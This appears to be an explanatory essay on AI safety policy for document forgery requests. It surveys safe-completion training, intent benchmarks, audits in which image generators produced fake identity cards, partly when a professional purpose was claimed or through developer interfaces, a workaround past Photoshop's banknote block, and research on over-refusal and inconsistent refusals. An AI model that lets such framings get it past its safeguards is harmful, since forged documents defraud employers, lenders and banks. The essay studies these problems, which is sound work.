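Suppose a user asks how people get forged payslips past a landlord's checks. Complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward, which is the product of the two, is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A general account of how landlords verify payslips might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. If the model adds some risky detail and the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, the reward falls to 0.45. The general account therefore gets the highest reward,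 and it is a reasonable answer both for a landlord who wants to spot fakes and for a tenant who wants to make one. A refusal that offers good alternatives also gets a higher reward than a bare one, because help can be indirect.

OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing used to depend largely on whether a request sought, or closely resembled a request for, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a detailed guide.

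Intent still matters somewhat. Both graders see the request as well as the answer, and a user who clearly says they want to do harm should get a refusal even if the information is otherwise allowed. But nothing in the method makes an unsafe answer acceptable because the user gave a good and honest reason for wanting it.

#### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in their safety training, which makes it the fairer test. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and collected four answers to each from every model. An AI grader sorted the requests into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning the user's intent was unclear. Most requests for documents would presumably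 be dual-use.

In the controlled pair, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

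Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They compared answers to 2,000 requests on illicit topics:

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: new training vs. refusal training | 90% vs. 87% | 53% vs. 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking vs. o3 | 90% vs. 85% | 56% vs. 32% |

The gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or more by declining more constructively, without giving the user any of what they asked for. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a useful alternative can score 3. In the controlled pair, safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the category that would include forgery. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

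An honest user can also get less help from the newer model. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the fireworks question that o3 had answered, and referred the user to the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. A professional who already had that data would have preferred o3's answer.

#### Why pictures are harder

The experiments covered only text. In a written answer about payslips, the model can often leave out the dangerous details and keep much of the value. This is harder with a picture of a driving licence, because the realism that makes it a good film prop also makes it dangerous. Making the picture more convincing raises *h* for the props department but lowers *s* for everyone.

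Some documents still have a good middle option. The budgeting class in request B can learn just as much from a receipt for an invented restaurant, although a careless employer might reimburse that too. For request D, the model can write the reference without a letterhead or signature, which a real manager can easily add. The museum in request C needs a close likeness, but few people could do much harm with a facsimile of an eighteenth-century letter, so the model has little reason to leave anything out.

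Request A is the difficult one. A licence from an imaginary state, or one with "PROP" printed across it, would work for a scene in which an actor flashes a wallet, but not for a close-up in a film set in Ohio. A card that convinces the audience in that close-up could also convince a doorman, and no amount of training on *h* × *s* can change that.

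## Do AI models respond correctly to differences in intent?

A model sees only the user's words, but researchers can still test whether it responds to the purpose those words express. They can change the expressed purpose while keeping the task the same, and check whether the answer changes wherever the purpose matters. They can also rephrase the request without changing its purpose. If the answer then changes substantially, the model is reacting to something other than what the user wants to do.

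Researchers have made both comparisons for written answers, but most tests of image generators have measured only whether they will produce a false document.

### One task, three purposes

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of requests, each about a single task. Every set has a benign version, a malicious version and an ambiguous version, called "dual-use". For example, a set about expense fraud might ask how accounting software detects altered receipts. The benign version could come from an auditor choosing software, the malicious version from an employee who wants to get an altered receipt approved, and the ambiguous version would leave the purpose unclear. Each set also includes four rewordings of the ambiguous version, making seven requests per set and 805 in total.

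The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and deception, and six kinds of task, such as explanation, planning and troubleshooting. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each request's purpose was clear and that the versions in a set differed in little besides purpose. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and agreed with nearly all the labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers. It scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to a number *H* between 0 and 1. It scored harm from 0 to 3, which they reduced to *S*, equal to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. They multiplied the two to get what they call utility:

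*U* = *H* × *S*

This resembles the reward in OpenAI's safe-completion training, except that a partly unsafe answer gets no credit here.

The researchers also counted how often a model answered all three versions of a task safely, because an average can hide inconsistency. Suppose two models each answer three sets of three versions, and each gives three unsafe answers. Both are safe 67% of the time. But if the first model's unsafe answers are all in one set and the second's are spread across all three, the first handles two complete sets safely and the second handles none. In the study, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across more complete sets.

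None of the 20 models came close to the maximum utility. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a safe answer to a malicious request usually can't be very helpful. On ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48. Most of the loss on these requests came from unsafe answers. Excessive caution explains little of it, because when a model answered both the benign and the ambiguous version of a request safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one.

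Models were most consistently safe on hate and harassment and on physical harm, and least consistently safe on hazardous substances and on privacy. Fraud and deception fell in the middle. Models did best when asked for a plan or procedure, and considerably worse when asked for an explanation or for help with a problem. This is a concern for forgery, since someone whose fake receipt has failed a check may well ask what went wrong.

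The models almost never refused ambiguous requests outright. They mostly gave one of three kinds of answer:

| Answer to an ambiguous request | Share of answers | Share graded unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the risky topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

The 58% is surprising because leaving out practical details is supposed to make an answer safer. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal mechanisms and weak points. For instance, a general account of how landlords check payslips may tell a dishonest tenant which checks they skip. The figures suggest that a model should not rely on vagueness alone to make an answer safe. They don't prove that general answers are worse than direct ones, since models may have given general answers to the riskier requests.

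### The same purpose in different words

The rewordings kept the meaning and ambiguity of the original request, so a model that responded to purpose should have treated all five versions alike. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53% of sets, answered all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%.

Some of this inconsistency may be chance. The researchers ran most of the models at their default settings, where a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same request differently the second time. Repeating each request unchanged would have shown how much of the variation came from the wording. Whether the cause is chance or wording, the safety of the answer depends on something unrelated to the user's purpose.

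Models can also recognise a risk and still give an unsafe answer. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, without showing it its earlier answers. Some models mostly recommended answering without restriction, so they had apparently missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given neither.

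The benchmark relies heavily on AI, so its results call for some caution. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and came first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and tied for second. That doesn't show bias, but a different writer and grader might have produced a different ranking. To check the grader, the students also scored 120 answers from one model. On ambiguous requests, the grader's harm scores averaged 0.71 points lower than theirs on a scale from 0 to 3, so the models may be less safe on such requests than the headline figures suggest.

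The benchmark tests written answers to single messages, and all its benign requests are honest. A model could get a perfect score and still help everyone who lied convincingly about their purpose.

### What a model infers about its user

A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches these numbers for the model's estimate of its user, including whether the user means well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of intent correctly predicted about nine times out of ten whether the model would refuse a request.

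That could just mean that a dangerous request makes its sender look dangerous. To test this, the researchers changed the estimate without changing the request. The model then refused less often, though it still refused most of the time. Inferred intent therefore has some independent effect on refusals but doesn't fully determine them. The researchers ran their refusal experiments only on this small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

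The estimate also seems to mix intent with manner. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the internal difference between well-meaning and adversarial users was nearly the same as the difference between friendly and hostile users, or between users who trust AI and those who are sceptical of it. A props manager who writes curtly and doubts that the model can do the job might therefore look somewhat like a person with bad intentions, even though forgery law does not link curtness or doubt to bad intent.

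Users who explain themselves don't always get more help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open models on harmless requests from sensitive categories. The models refused more often when the researchers added a claim of authority that the models couldn't check. The same claim had a much weaker effect in German than in French, which is hard to explain if the models were judging the user's purpose.

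### Image generators and harmful requests

Image generators rarely refuse requests, even when the purpose is plainly bad. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 11 generators with 669 requests for images that would help someone do harm, including images for financial fraud and forged credentials. Five people reviewed each request, and at least four had to agree that it specified a clear harmful objective. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. The highest refusal rate was 5.38%, for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

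Zhu and colleagues didn't ask for the same images for harmless purposes, so their results can't show whether a bad purpose makes any difference. If the generators refused almost none of the harmless versions, even a 2% refusal rate for requests with a bad purpose would suggest slight sensitivity to purpose.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes, suggests that a sensitive topic may matter more than a harmful purpose, at least for one image generator. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the study's requests, some of which were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. It refused 2.99% of the harmful requests in the earlier test. GPT Image 2 showed the opposite pattern, returning no image for only 0.3% of the stereotype requests. The two studies used different requests, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap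 for Nano Banana 2 is large.

A separate audit, AI or Not's *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (June 2026), tested 16 image generators on identity documents from 17 countries. It reports that they produced a document in 69 of 75 attempts, or 92%. AI or Not sells software for detecting AI images, so an alarming result is good for its business. The audit also made fewer than five attempts per generator on average, which is too few to compare the generators reliably.

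Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* describes an audit in which no generator refused every request in both its consumer app and its interface for software developers. Two products refused to make children's identity documents in their apps but made them through the developer interface. The audit also found that generators complied more readily when a request claimed a professional purpose.

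The audit counts every identity document a generator produces as a failure. This standard ignores purpose, much as section 1028(a)(1) does, so a generator would fail even for making a card for an honest film crew. The 92% figure shows that most of these products don't enforce a ban on such documents, but not whether they can tell an honest request from a dishonest one.

### Four answers to one identity card

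In *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Abrar describes how researchers at Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that studies misinformation, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same series of requests. They asked each to put a new photograph and false details on a sample of Bangladesh's national identity card.

Gemini and Grok altered the card without a warning, but Grok stretched the photograph. ChatGPT replaced the photograph but refused to change the names. While carrying out a later request, it changed some of the details it had refused to change, and it then refused to alter the signature. Claude made crude edits, warned repeatedly that using a forged card could be illegal, and also refused to alter the signature.

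The answers changed again with cards from other places. Claude had partly edited the Bangladeshi card, but it refused outright to make a Malaysian card for Anwar Ibrahim, the country's prime minister, or an Arizona card for Donald Trump. The Bangladeshi card was for an invented person, so it isn't clear whether Claude refused because of the place or the famous name. ChatGPT replaced the photographs on the Malaysian and Arizona cards but refused to change anything else.

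The researchers' purpose was the same throughout, so it can't explain the different answers. A user would also learn little by asking a product about its rules. When the researchers later asked Gemini whether it would make a fake national identity card, it answered that it would always refuse.

### Whom would the documents fool?

A false document only has to get past its checker, which may be a person, software or a forensic examiner. The evidence differs for each.

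The generated documents do worst under forensic examination. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (January 2026), Vinogradov inspected images from generators including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana. The generators reproduced the general layout and colours of identity documents, but smoothed over security patterns and distorted tiny print. Portraits had an even, digital texture instead of the marks left by engraving or ink. Vinogradov concluded that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that look authentic to an expert. This was one expert's qualitative assessment, and it didn't measure how often a forgery would pass.

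Newer work partly supports that conclusion. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from July, found that AI tools leave fewer of the traditional traces of cutting and pasting but don't yet produce identity documents that are flawless throughout. In *IDSPACE* (2026), GPT-Image-1 changed the background of a sample card enough for a person to notice easily, though that model is older than GPT Image 2. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, fabricated evidence was the least usable kind of harmful image, but it still scored 3.57 out of 5, well above the bottom of the scale. Persuasive material scored 4.09.

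Automated checks are less dependable. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors of AI-generated images on documents such as receipts and invoices. Half the documents in each test were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detector averaged 70.2% accuracy. On documents made with GPT Image 2, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 52%. A detector the researchers trained on documents averaged 85.3%, but it did no better than guessing on documents that were created digitally and then edited with Nano Banana 2. AI or Not claims that its software caught every identity document in its own audit, but these results make that claim hard to generalise.

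Such detectors look for signs that AI made an image, but these signs do not establish that a document is false. A café, for example, may use AI to lay out a genuine receipt. A bank can also check an identity document in other ways, such as by asking the customer to tilt it on video so that the hologram moves.

People may do worse still when they have no reason to be suspicious. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, with the owner's consent, to produce 134 false documents for three invented loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each examined one applicant's file without being told that anything was wrong. Reviewers pointed to a real sign of the editing in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). Each sign was a mismatch between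 account or taxpayer numbers, and nobody identified an edit from how it looked.

With three reviewers and no untouched documents for comparison, the study can't establish a general detection rate, and it was written by employees of a company that sells fraud detection. But it does suggest why a document can be useful to a fraudster even if it wouldn't pass a forensic examination. Nobody is likely to forensically examine the restaurant receipt from request B, and an employer's reference may get no more than a quick read. Even the licence in request A might be checked only by a doorman with a torch. Vinogradov also warns that blur, poor light and low resolution can hide the flaws an examiner would look for, and a fraudster who submits a photograph can deliberately choose a bad one.

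### What about honest requests?

*OVERT* (2025), an early large-scale benchmark of how often image generators refuse harmless requests, found such refusals widespread across several categories. But there seems to be no published test of how often generators refuse lawful requests for receipts, letters, certificates or identity cards. Their low refusal rates for harmful requests are only weak evidence that honest users often get what they ask for, because the stereotype study shows that a generator can allow harmful requests and still refuse neutral ones.

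The closest evidence comes from filters that check finished images. Zhu and colleagues tested several on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds, such as guides, notices and documents. Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the image, and 43% when also given the user's request. It flagged none of the harmless images in either test. So a company can help at least some filters catch many more harmful images by including the request. The researchers' own method caught up to 90.8% from the image alone, also without flagging any harmless images.

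That result is less encouraging for film props than it looks. The harmless images contained no deceptive claims, so a filter could separate them from the harmful ones by their content. Filtering by content wouldn't work for request A, because honest and dishonest users may want the same picture.

The evidence for sensitivity to intent is stronger for text than for documents. A language model's estimate of its user can affect whether it refuses the same request, although rewording an ambiguous request may also change whether the answer is safe. Published tests of document generators show that they seldom refuse harmful requests and that their responses vary even when the purpose stays the same. The tests don't show whether honest and dishonest reasons lead to different responses. Researchers could test this by requesting the same receipt for a budgeting class, for a false expense claim and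 without a stated reason, and rewording each request several times. If rewording a request changed the responses as much as changing its purpose did, the results would give little reason to think that the generator was responding to intent.

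## Do refusals that ignore purpose block too much or too little?

A refusal rule that ignores purpose blocks some harmless requests and allows some harmful ones. Which error is worse depends largely on who asks for documents that could be used as forgeries, and on what they could do without the model.

### Honest uses for false documents

Film-makers needed fake money long before image models existed. 99% Invisible's *Money Makers* recounts that early producers, who could not legally copy dollars, often used Mexican banknotes that had lost their value after the revolution. Productions may now film real dollars, but this takes some care. The San Francisco Fed's *U.S. Currency's Starring Role in Film* describes a Federal Reserve employee who spent days on the set of a 2003 commercial, handing an actor new $20 notes and keeping them in sight at all times. The scene in *The Dark Knight* where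 the Joker burns a huge pile of cash could not be filmed that way.

For *Rush Hour 2*, a prop house supplied notes with a face value of about $1 billion, which the crew blew up in Las Vegas. Some of the notes reached people who spent them. Deseret News' *Agents target use of bogus movie cash* reports that the Secret Service knew of 19 notes passed in Las Vegas and Los Angeles and seized more than $200 million in prop money. The notes were the same size as real ones, which the form rules forbid, but another prop-house owner complained that notes of a lawful size look like "play money" on screen. The supplier lost over $100,000, according to 99% Invisible, but faced no other penalty. A different supplier, RJ Rappaport, spent three years discussing designs with the Secret Service before agents were comfortable with one.

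Film productions want prop money for honest reasons, but the copies can still do harm. People have passed some of them as real, often after extras or bystanders carried them off the set. The Secret Service estimates the total at more than $2 million since the early 2000s, which is a small sum for so many years.

People who build forgery detectors also need large numbers of false documents. Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents* that these are hard to collect. Real identity documents contain personal information, so nobody can publish a large set, and forged ones are scarce and vary from one fraudster to the next.

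One solution is to invent the designs. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, drew 13 card templates that resemble official documents but belong to no country. They filled them in with random personal details in ten languages and real faces from public collections, printed 362 cards on plastic, and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. This avoided the legal problems of tampering with official documents and also made better test material. Some earlier datasets started from official specimens with the word "specimen" digitally removed, so even the supposedly genuine cards contained traces of editing.

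Invented designs don't suit every project, because a detector that has to recognise the layout of a Nevada card needs pictures of Nevada cards. *IDNet* (2024) offers 837,060 synthetic documents of 20 types, many modelled on real American and European ones. According to Vinogradov, *IDNet* used the image model Stable Diffusion to remove personal details from public sample documents, and ChatGPT to invent new details. A strict ban on editing identity cards would have prevented that removal. Fu and colleagues also used image generators to produce the documents for their detection tests. They released only what the generators' terms allowed, and they forbid anyone to use the collection for deception.

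There is less evidence of demand from museums and classrooms. Nobody seems to have counted how often curators ask for facsimiles like the one in request C or teachers ask for receipts.

### What a list of objects leaves out

A rule that ignores purpose has to specify which documents it covers, and the obvious candidates are banknotes, passports and licences. But a lot of cheating involves more ordinary documents, such as receipts. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025) describes an employee who used AI-generated receipts to claim for flights and hotels in Bangkok without ever having been there. The employee's company found out through AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses. The University of Technology Sydney commentary *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a consultant who saves about $1,200 in tax by generating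 receipts for $4,000 of expenses that never happened.

If the company added receipts to its list, the model would turn away the budgeting teacher, a café without a till, a programmer who needs sample receipts to test accounting software, and people who have lost a genuine receipt. People who have lost receipts are not the main users of this method, however. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports a survey of American and British employees in which about three times as many had invented a purchase as had used AI to recreate a lost receipt.

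Banning a list of objects works even worse for letters. A ban on letters with a company's name at the top would block much ordinary office work, and no list of objects can separate the manager's draft in request D from the applicant's forgery.

### Banknote detection

Colour copiers and image editors have refused to handle banknotes for more than twenty years, whatever the user's purpose. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, explains that copiers look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their notes. Image editors instead use the Counterfeit Deterrence System, whose workings were secret. Murdoch investigated it by cropping pictures of notes to see which pieces the software still recognised.

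According to Mitchell, in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the system relies on a digital watermark hidden in the note's artwork. When a program detects the watermark, it stops, displays a message and directs the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. So the software checks for a mark the issuer put in the note and has no information about the user's reasons.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group runs the system for 36 central banks and note-printing authorities. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that manufacturers adopt the system voluntarily and that it doesn't track users. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks gave the industry the code for free, and that a Federal Reserve spokeswoman, citing confidentiality agreements, would not say how many companies used it.

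Adobe added the system to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003 without telling customers. They found out in January 2004, after one complained online that the program behaved strangely with a picture of a $20 note. CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* reports that people objected to censorship, and some feared that Adobe would block copyrighted or adult pictures next. Security expert Bruce Schneier called the software a great system that stopped casual counterfeiters, and could not think of any ill effects. Gene Spafford, another security expert, thought Adobe should have told its customers prominently, and wondered how closely the central banks had let Adobe examine the code.

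Photoshop blocked images of Bank of England notes for Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, even though he had the Bank's written permission to reproduce them, as English law requires. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) reports that Adobe's support staff told him to ask the Bank for special notes that Photoshop could scan, but the Bank had never heard of them. Network World's *No can scan* reports that Photoshop also recognised a note in another user's picture, even though the note was fluttering like a flag and its colours were nowhere near the real ones.

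The system still blocks harmless pictures. *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (Ripps, 2025) describes a photograph Ripps took of a receipt and some cash. Ripps only wanted to open the photograph, but the error message was about printing banknotes.

Adobe knew from the start that its system would block lawful uses. In *Cat's out of the bag*, an email to American officials, Foster (2004) passed on a statement that Adobe's Kevin Connor had drafted for customers. Connor admitted that the system would stop people from scanning their own banknotes "even if your usage intent is entirely within legal boundaries". Customers could instead get official pictures, which Photoshop would open, from the central bank or the government printer. In the United States, the U.S. Currency Education Program's *Multimedia Library* has pictures of banknotes to download. This option works less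 well where the issuer has no pictures to offer, as Sheldon discovered.

The system also let a good deal through. In a forum thread started by Larmon, *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, users found that ImageReady, an Adobe companion program, opened a file that Photoshop had refused, and that they could then continue editing it in Photoshop. A news report quoted in Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* called the protection "little more than a speed bump". Weak protection may still be useful. A Bank of Canada official told CBS News that nearly all counterfeit money in Canada came from home computers and ink-jet printers, and people who counterfeit that way may give up easily. But there seem to be no published figures on how many counterfeits the system has prevented.

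AI companies can't easily copy this arrangement for other documents. A country has only a few banknote designs and the issuer controls them all, so it can hide a mark in each one and give approved images to people who need them. Restaurant receipts have no hidden mark, and an image generator that draws a licence from scratch may not reproduce one. A filter would therefore have to judge these documents by appearance, and would probably make more mistakes.

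### When is it better to refuse everyone?

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for the same kind of document, and 200 of them (2%) are malicious, but it can't identify which. Suppose also that refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm and helping a malicious user does 60. (These numbers are invented.) Refusing everyone then does 9,800 units of harm, one for each honest user, while helping everyone does 200 × 60 = 12,000. Refusal is the better policy here, even though 98% of the people refused are honest.

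More generally, let *p* be the malicious share, *c* the cost of a false refusal and *h* the harm from helping one malicious user. Refusing everyone is better if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

With a harm of 60, refusal makes sense only if the malicious share exceeds 1/61, or about 1.6%. With a harm of 20, helping everyone causes 4,000 units of harm and is clearly better than refusing, and the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

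Instead of refusing everyone or helping everyone, the model could give everyone a copy with "PROP" printed across it. If the mark causes each honest user a loss of 0.3 units and cuts the harm from each malicious user from 60 units to 6, the total is 2,940 + 1,200 = 4,140 units, far below the total for either of the other two policies. The result depends on how hard the mark is to remove and on whether honest users can use a marked copy. The film crew that needs a close-up, for example, could not use one.

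Rough estimates of harm show why receipts and identity papers may need different rules. PYMNTS reports that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted 1,471 AI-generated receipts claiming $148,143, or about $100 each. If a false refusal wastes five minutes, worth perhaps $2, a fake receipt does 50 times as much harm, and refusing everyone breaks even when just under 2% of requests are fraudulent. A false passport that helps someone take out a $10,000 loan and disappear would do 5,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. On those figures, one such request in 5,000 would be enough to justify refusing everyone.

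### Counting only the harm that a refusal prevents

These figures still overstate the case for refusing, because some people the model refuses will get their document elsewhere. If two-thirds of the 200 malicious users would have found an equally good fake, refusing them all prevents only 4,000 units of harm, not 12,000. This has the same effect as lowering the harm per user from 60 to 20, and it makes helping the better policy. Honest users also have alternatives, such as a teacher who can make a receipt in a spreadsheet, which is one reason to count a false refusal as little as 1 unit of harm.

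Dishonest users had alternatives, such as template websites for receipts and OnlyFake for identity documents. UTS argues the opposite using the "fraud triangle", a standard account on which fraud needs an incentive, a rationalisation and an opportunity. Many people have had the first two but lacked the skill to make a convincing document. An employee who would never have looked for a template site may well try the chatbot already open on their screen.

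Conflicting figures from AppZen bear on whether AI adds to fraud or replaces older methods. The Star reported in September 2025 that AI chatbots had made about 30% of the fraudulent receipts AppZen caught, and that the total it caught had risen by about 30% since May 2024. For every 100 it caught before, it would now catch 130, with 39 from AI and 91 from older methods. The older methods would have lost only 9, so about three-quarters of the AI fakes would be additional fraud. But *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives a different AppZen figure for the same month, with AI making about 14% of fraudulent documents. Then 18 of the 130 would come from AI and 112 from older methods, so the older methods would have grown too, and AI would explain only part of the increase. Neither calculation allows for AppZen gaining customers or getting better at spotting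 fakes.

Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that AI's share of fake receipts had reached 70.8% by May 2026. That share is weak evidence of net harm without the total number of fakes, because people may have switched from other tools. An AppZen co-founder said that fake receipts were still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. Most fakes were for small amounts, chosen to stay under the limit for automatic approval, and one employee had submitted 45 of them averaging just under $50.

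AppZen sells fraud detection, so independent figures would be better, but the available ones measure something broader. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about the largest case they investigated in the past 18 months. About 13% of the cases in its latest survey, as The Star reported, involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. That includes all methods of expense fraud, and asking for the largest case pushes the loss figure up. For identity documents, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* cites $27 billion lost to identity fraud in the United States in 2024 and more than $800 million lost to AI-related cybercrime in 2025. The first total includes fraud without false documents, and the second includes AI crimes of every kind. American financial regulators and the FBI have confirmed that criminals use AI to fake identity documents for bank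 and loan fraud, but not how often.

So nobody can yet estimate *h* with much confidence. For receipts, the harm per document seems modest, and much of it might happen even if the AI refuses. For identity documents, the harm could be very large, so a refusal may be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small fraction of it.

### Blunt rules and honest people

A model that could sort honest requests from dishonest ones could do better than any of these policies. Schauer's general case for rules starts from doubt about that kind of ability. Someone allowed to look past a rule to its purpose will sometimes do better than the rule and sometimes worse. If we have good reason to distrust their judgement, we may get better results overall by having them follow the rule, even when it gives a silly answer.

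Rewording an ambiguous request can change whether a language model's answer is safe, which is some reason to distrust its judgement here. A fixed rule also lets people plan. A studio that knows the model won't draw licences can hire a prop maker on the first day instead of spending an afternoon trying different prompts. And people have no reason to lie about their purpose if the rule ignores it.

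These advantages depend on the model following the rule, and training can produce something cruder. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small language models on examples of refusals, then asked them harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. When the examples contained a stock phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" followed by a reason, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered only 40% of the harmless questions. When the researchers removed the stock phrase and kept the reason, it answered 65%, and when the reason named what was wrong with the particular request, it answered 75%. That last version still complied with 5% or less of the harmful requests on each of two tests. A company that trains a model to refuse "anything about counterfeits" may therefore end up with a blunt and unpredictable one that won't tell a shopkeeper how to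 recognise a fake banknote.

Honest users can also object that a blunt rule is unfair to them. It blocks them although they have done nothing wrong, while the people it aims at can often use other tools. It treats everyone alike by ignoring the difference between honest and dishonest users, which most people think matters a great deal. Sheldon had done everything the law required, and the software still took no account of the Bank of England's permission.

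That objection is strongest where people cannot get an exception in practice. A designer who is refused a picture of a banknote loses only a few minutes if an official one can be downloaded. Rappaport needed three years and unusual help from the Secret Service, which a student film-maker would not get. A company that refuses all realistic licences can reduce the unfairness by letting props departments and detector researchers prove who they are, but the check has to be quick and cheap enough for small productions. Checking people who request receipts would probably cost more than the harm it prevented.

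## How much does a stated purpose prove?

Prosecutors in forgery cases seldom have a confession, so they usually have to prove intent from the accused's actions. Judges have therefore had to decide which facts show a plan to deceive and which are equally consistent with innocence. A model has the same problem when a user gives an explanation it can't check, but with much less evidence.

### How courts infer intent

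New York's highest court has ruled in two cases on people who carried counterfeit money but hadn't tried to spend it. In the first, police watched Eric Bailey reach for customers' bags in fast-food restaurants in Manhattan, arrested him, and found three counterfeit $10 notes in his pocket. A remark he made at the police station showed that he knew they were fake. The trial judge asked why a thief would carry such notes unless he planned to pass them to a shop worker.

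Jones (2009), writing for five of the seven judges in *People v Bailey*, rejected the view that knowledge alone is enough to prove intent. If it were, the accused would have to give an innocent reason, and the statute's intent requirement would have no effect. Jones also noted that the officers had watched Bailey for at least an hour and a half without seeing him buy anything.

Ten years later the same court upheld the conviction of Clinton Britt, who had 17 counterfeit notes totaling $300. In *People v Britt*, Fahey (2019) relied on the amount, on Britt's presence among tourists in Times Square, and above all on a rubber band that kept the fake notes apart from $148 in real money. A Secret Service agent had testified that people who pass counterfeits often keep them separate. Fahey thought a jury could conclude that Britt wanted to be able to produce either kind quickly.

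Judge Wilson dissented, arguing that people who had fake notes and did not want to spend them would also keep them apart from their real money, so the rubber band proved nothing. Wilson observed that people who pass counterfeits also tend to wear trousers, which nobody considers evidence of fraud. The agent had described people who pass counterfeits without comparing them with people who only carry them.

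Wilson's test works for models too. A fact about a request is evidence of bad intent only if honest users are less likely than dishonest ones to produce it. In *Rodriguez* (2011), an earlier New York case about forged identity papers, the court counted it against the defendant that he had posed for the photographs on them. But a film crew making the licence in request A also needs a photograph of an actor, so an uploaded portrait is very weak evidence of bad intent. A question about getting the licence past a bank's checks is stronger evidence, because a film crew has no use for the answer.

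The number of forged documents a person holds is less reliable evidence of intent than it seems. In the New York case *People v Batson*, the defendant admitted knowing that his 43 notes were counterfeit, but the appeal judges threw out the convictions because nothing showed what he meant to do with them. Using the document is much better evidence. In *People v Credel*, also from New York, the defendant made an expensive purchase with a payment card that somebody had altered so that a third party would get the bill. The judges inferred his intent from that purchase. They also found his story about how he got the card incredible, and his testimony contained admissions that helped to show he knew it was forged.

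A model answers before anyone uses the document, so it never has the evidence that settled *Credel*. But it may see signs that a user is preparing to deceive someone. A user who wants a receipt for a budgeting class has no obvious reason to ask for yesterday's date, the restaurant next to their office, and a total just under their employer's limit for automatic approval.

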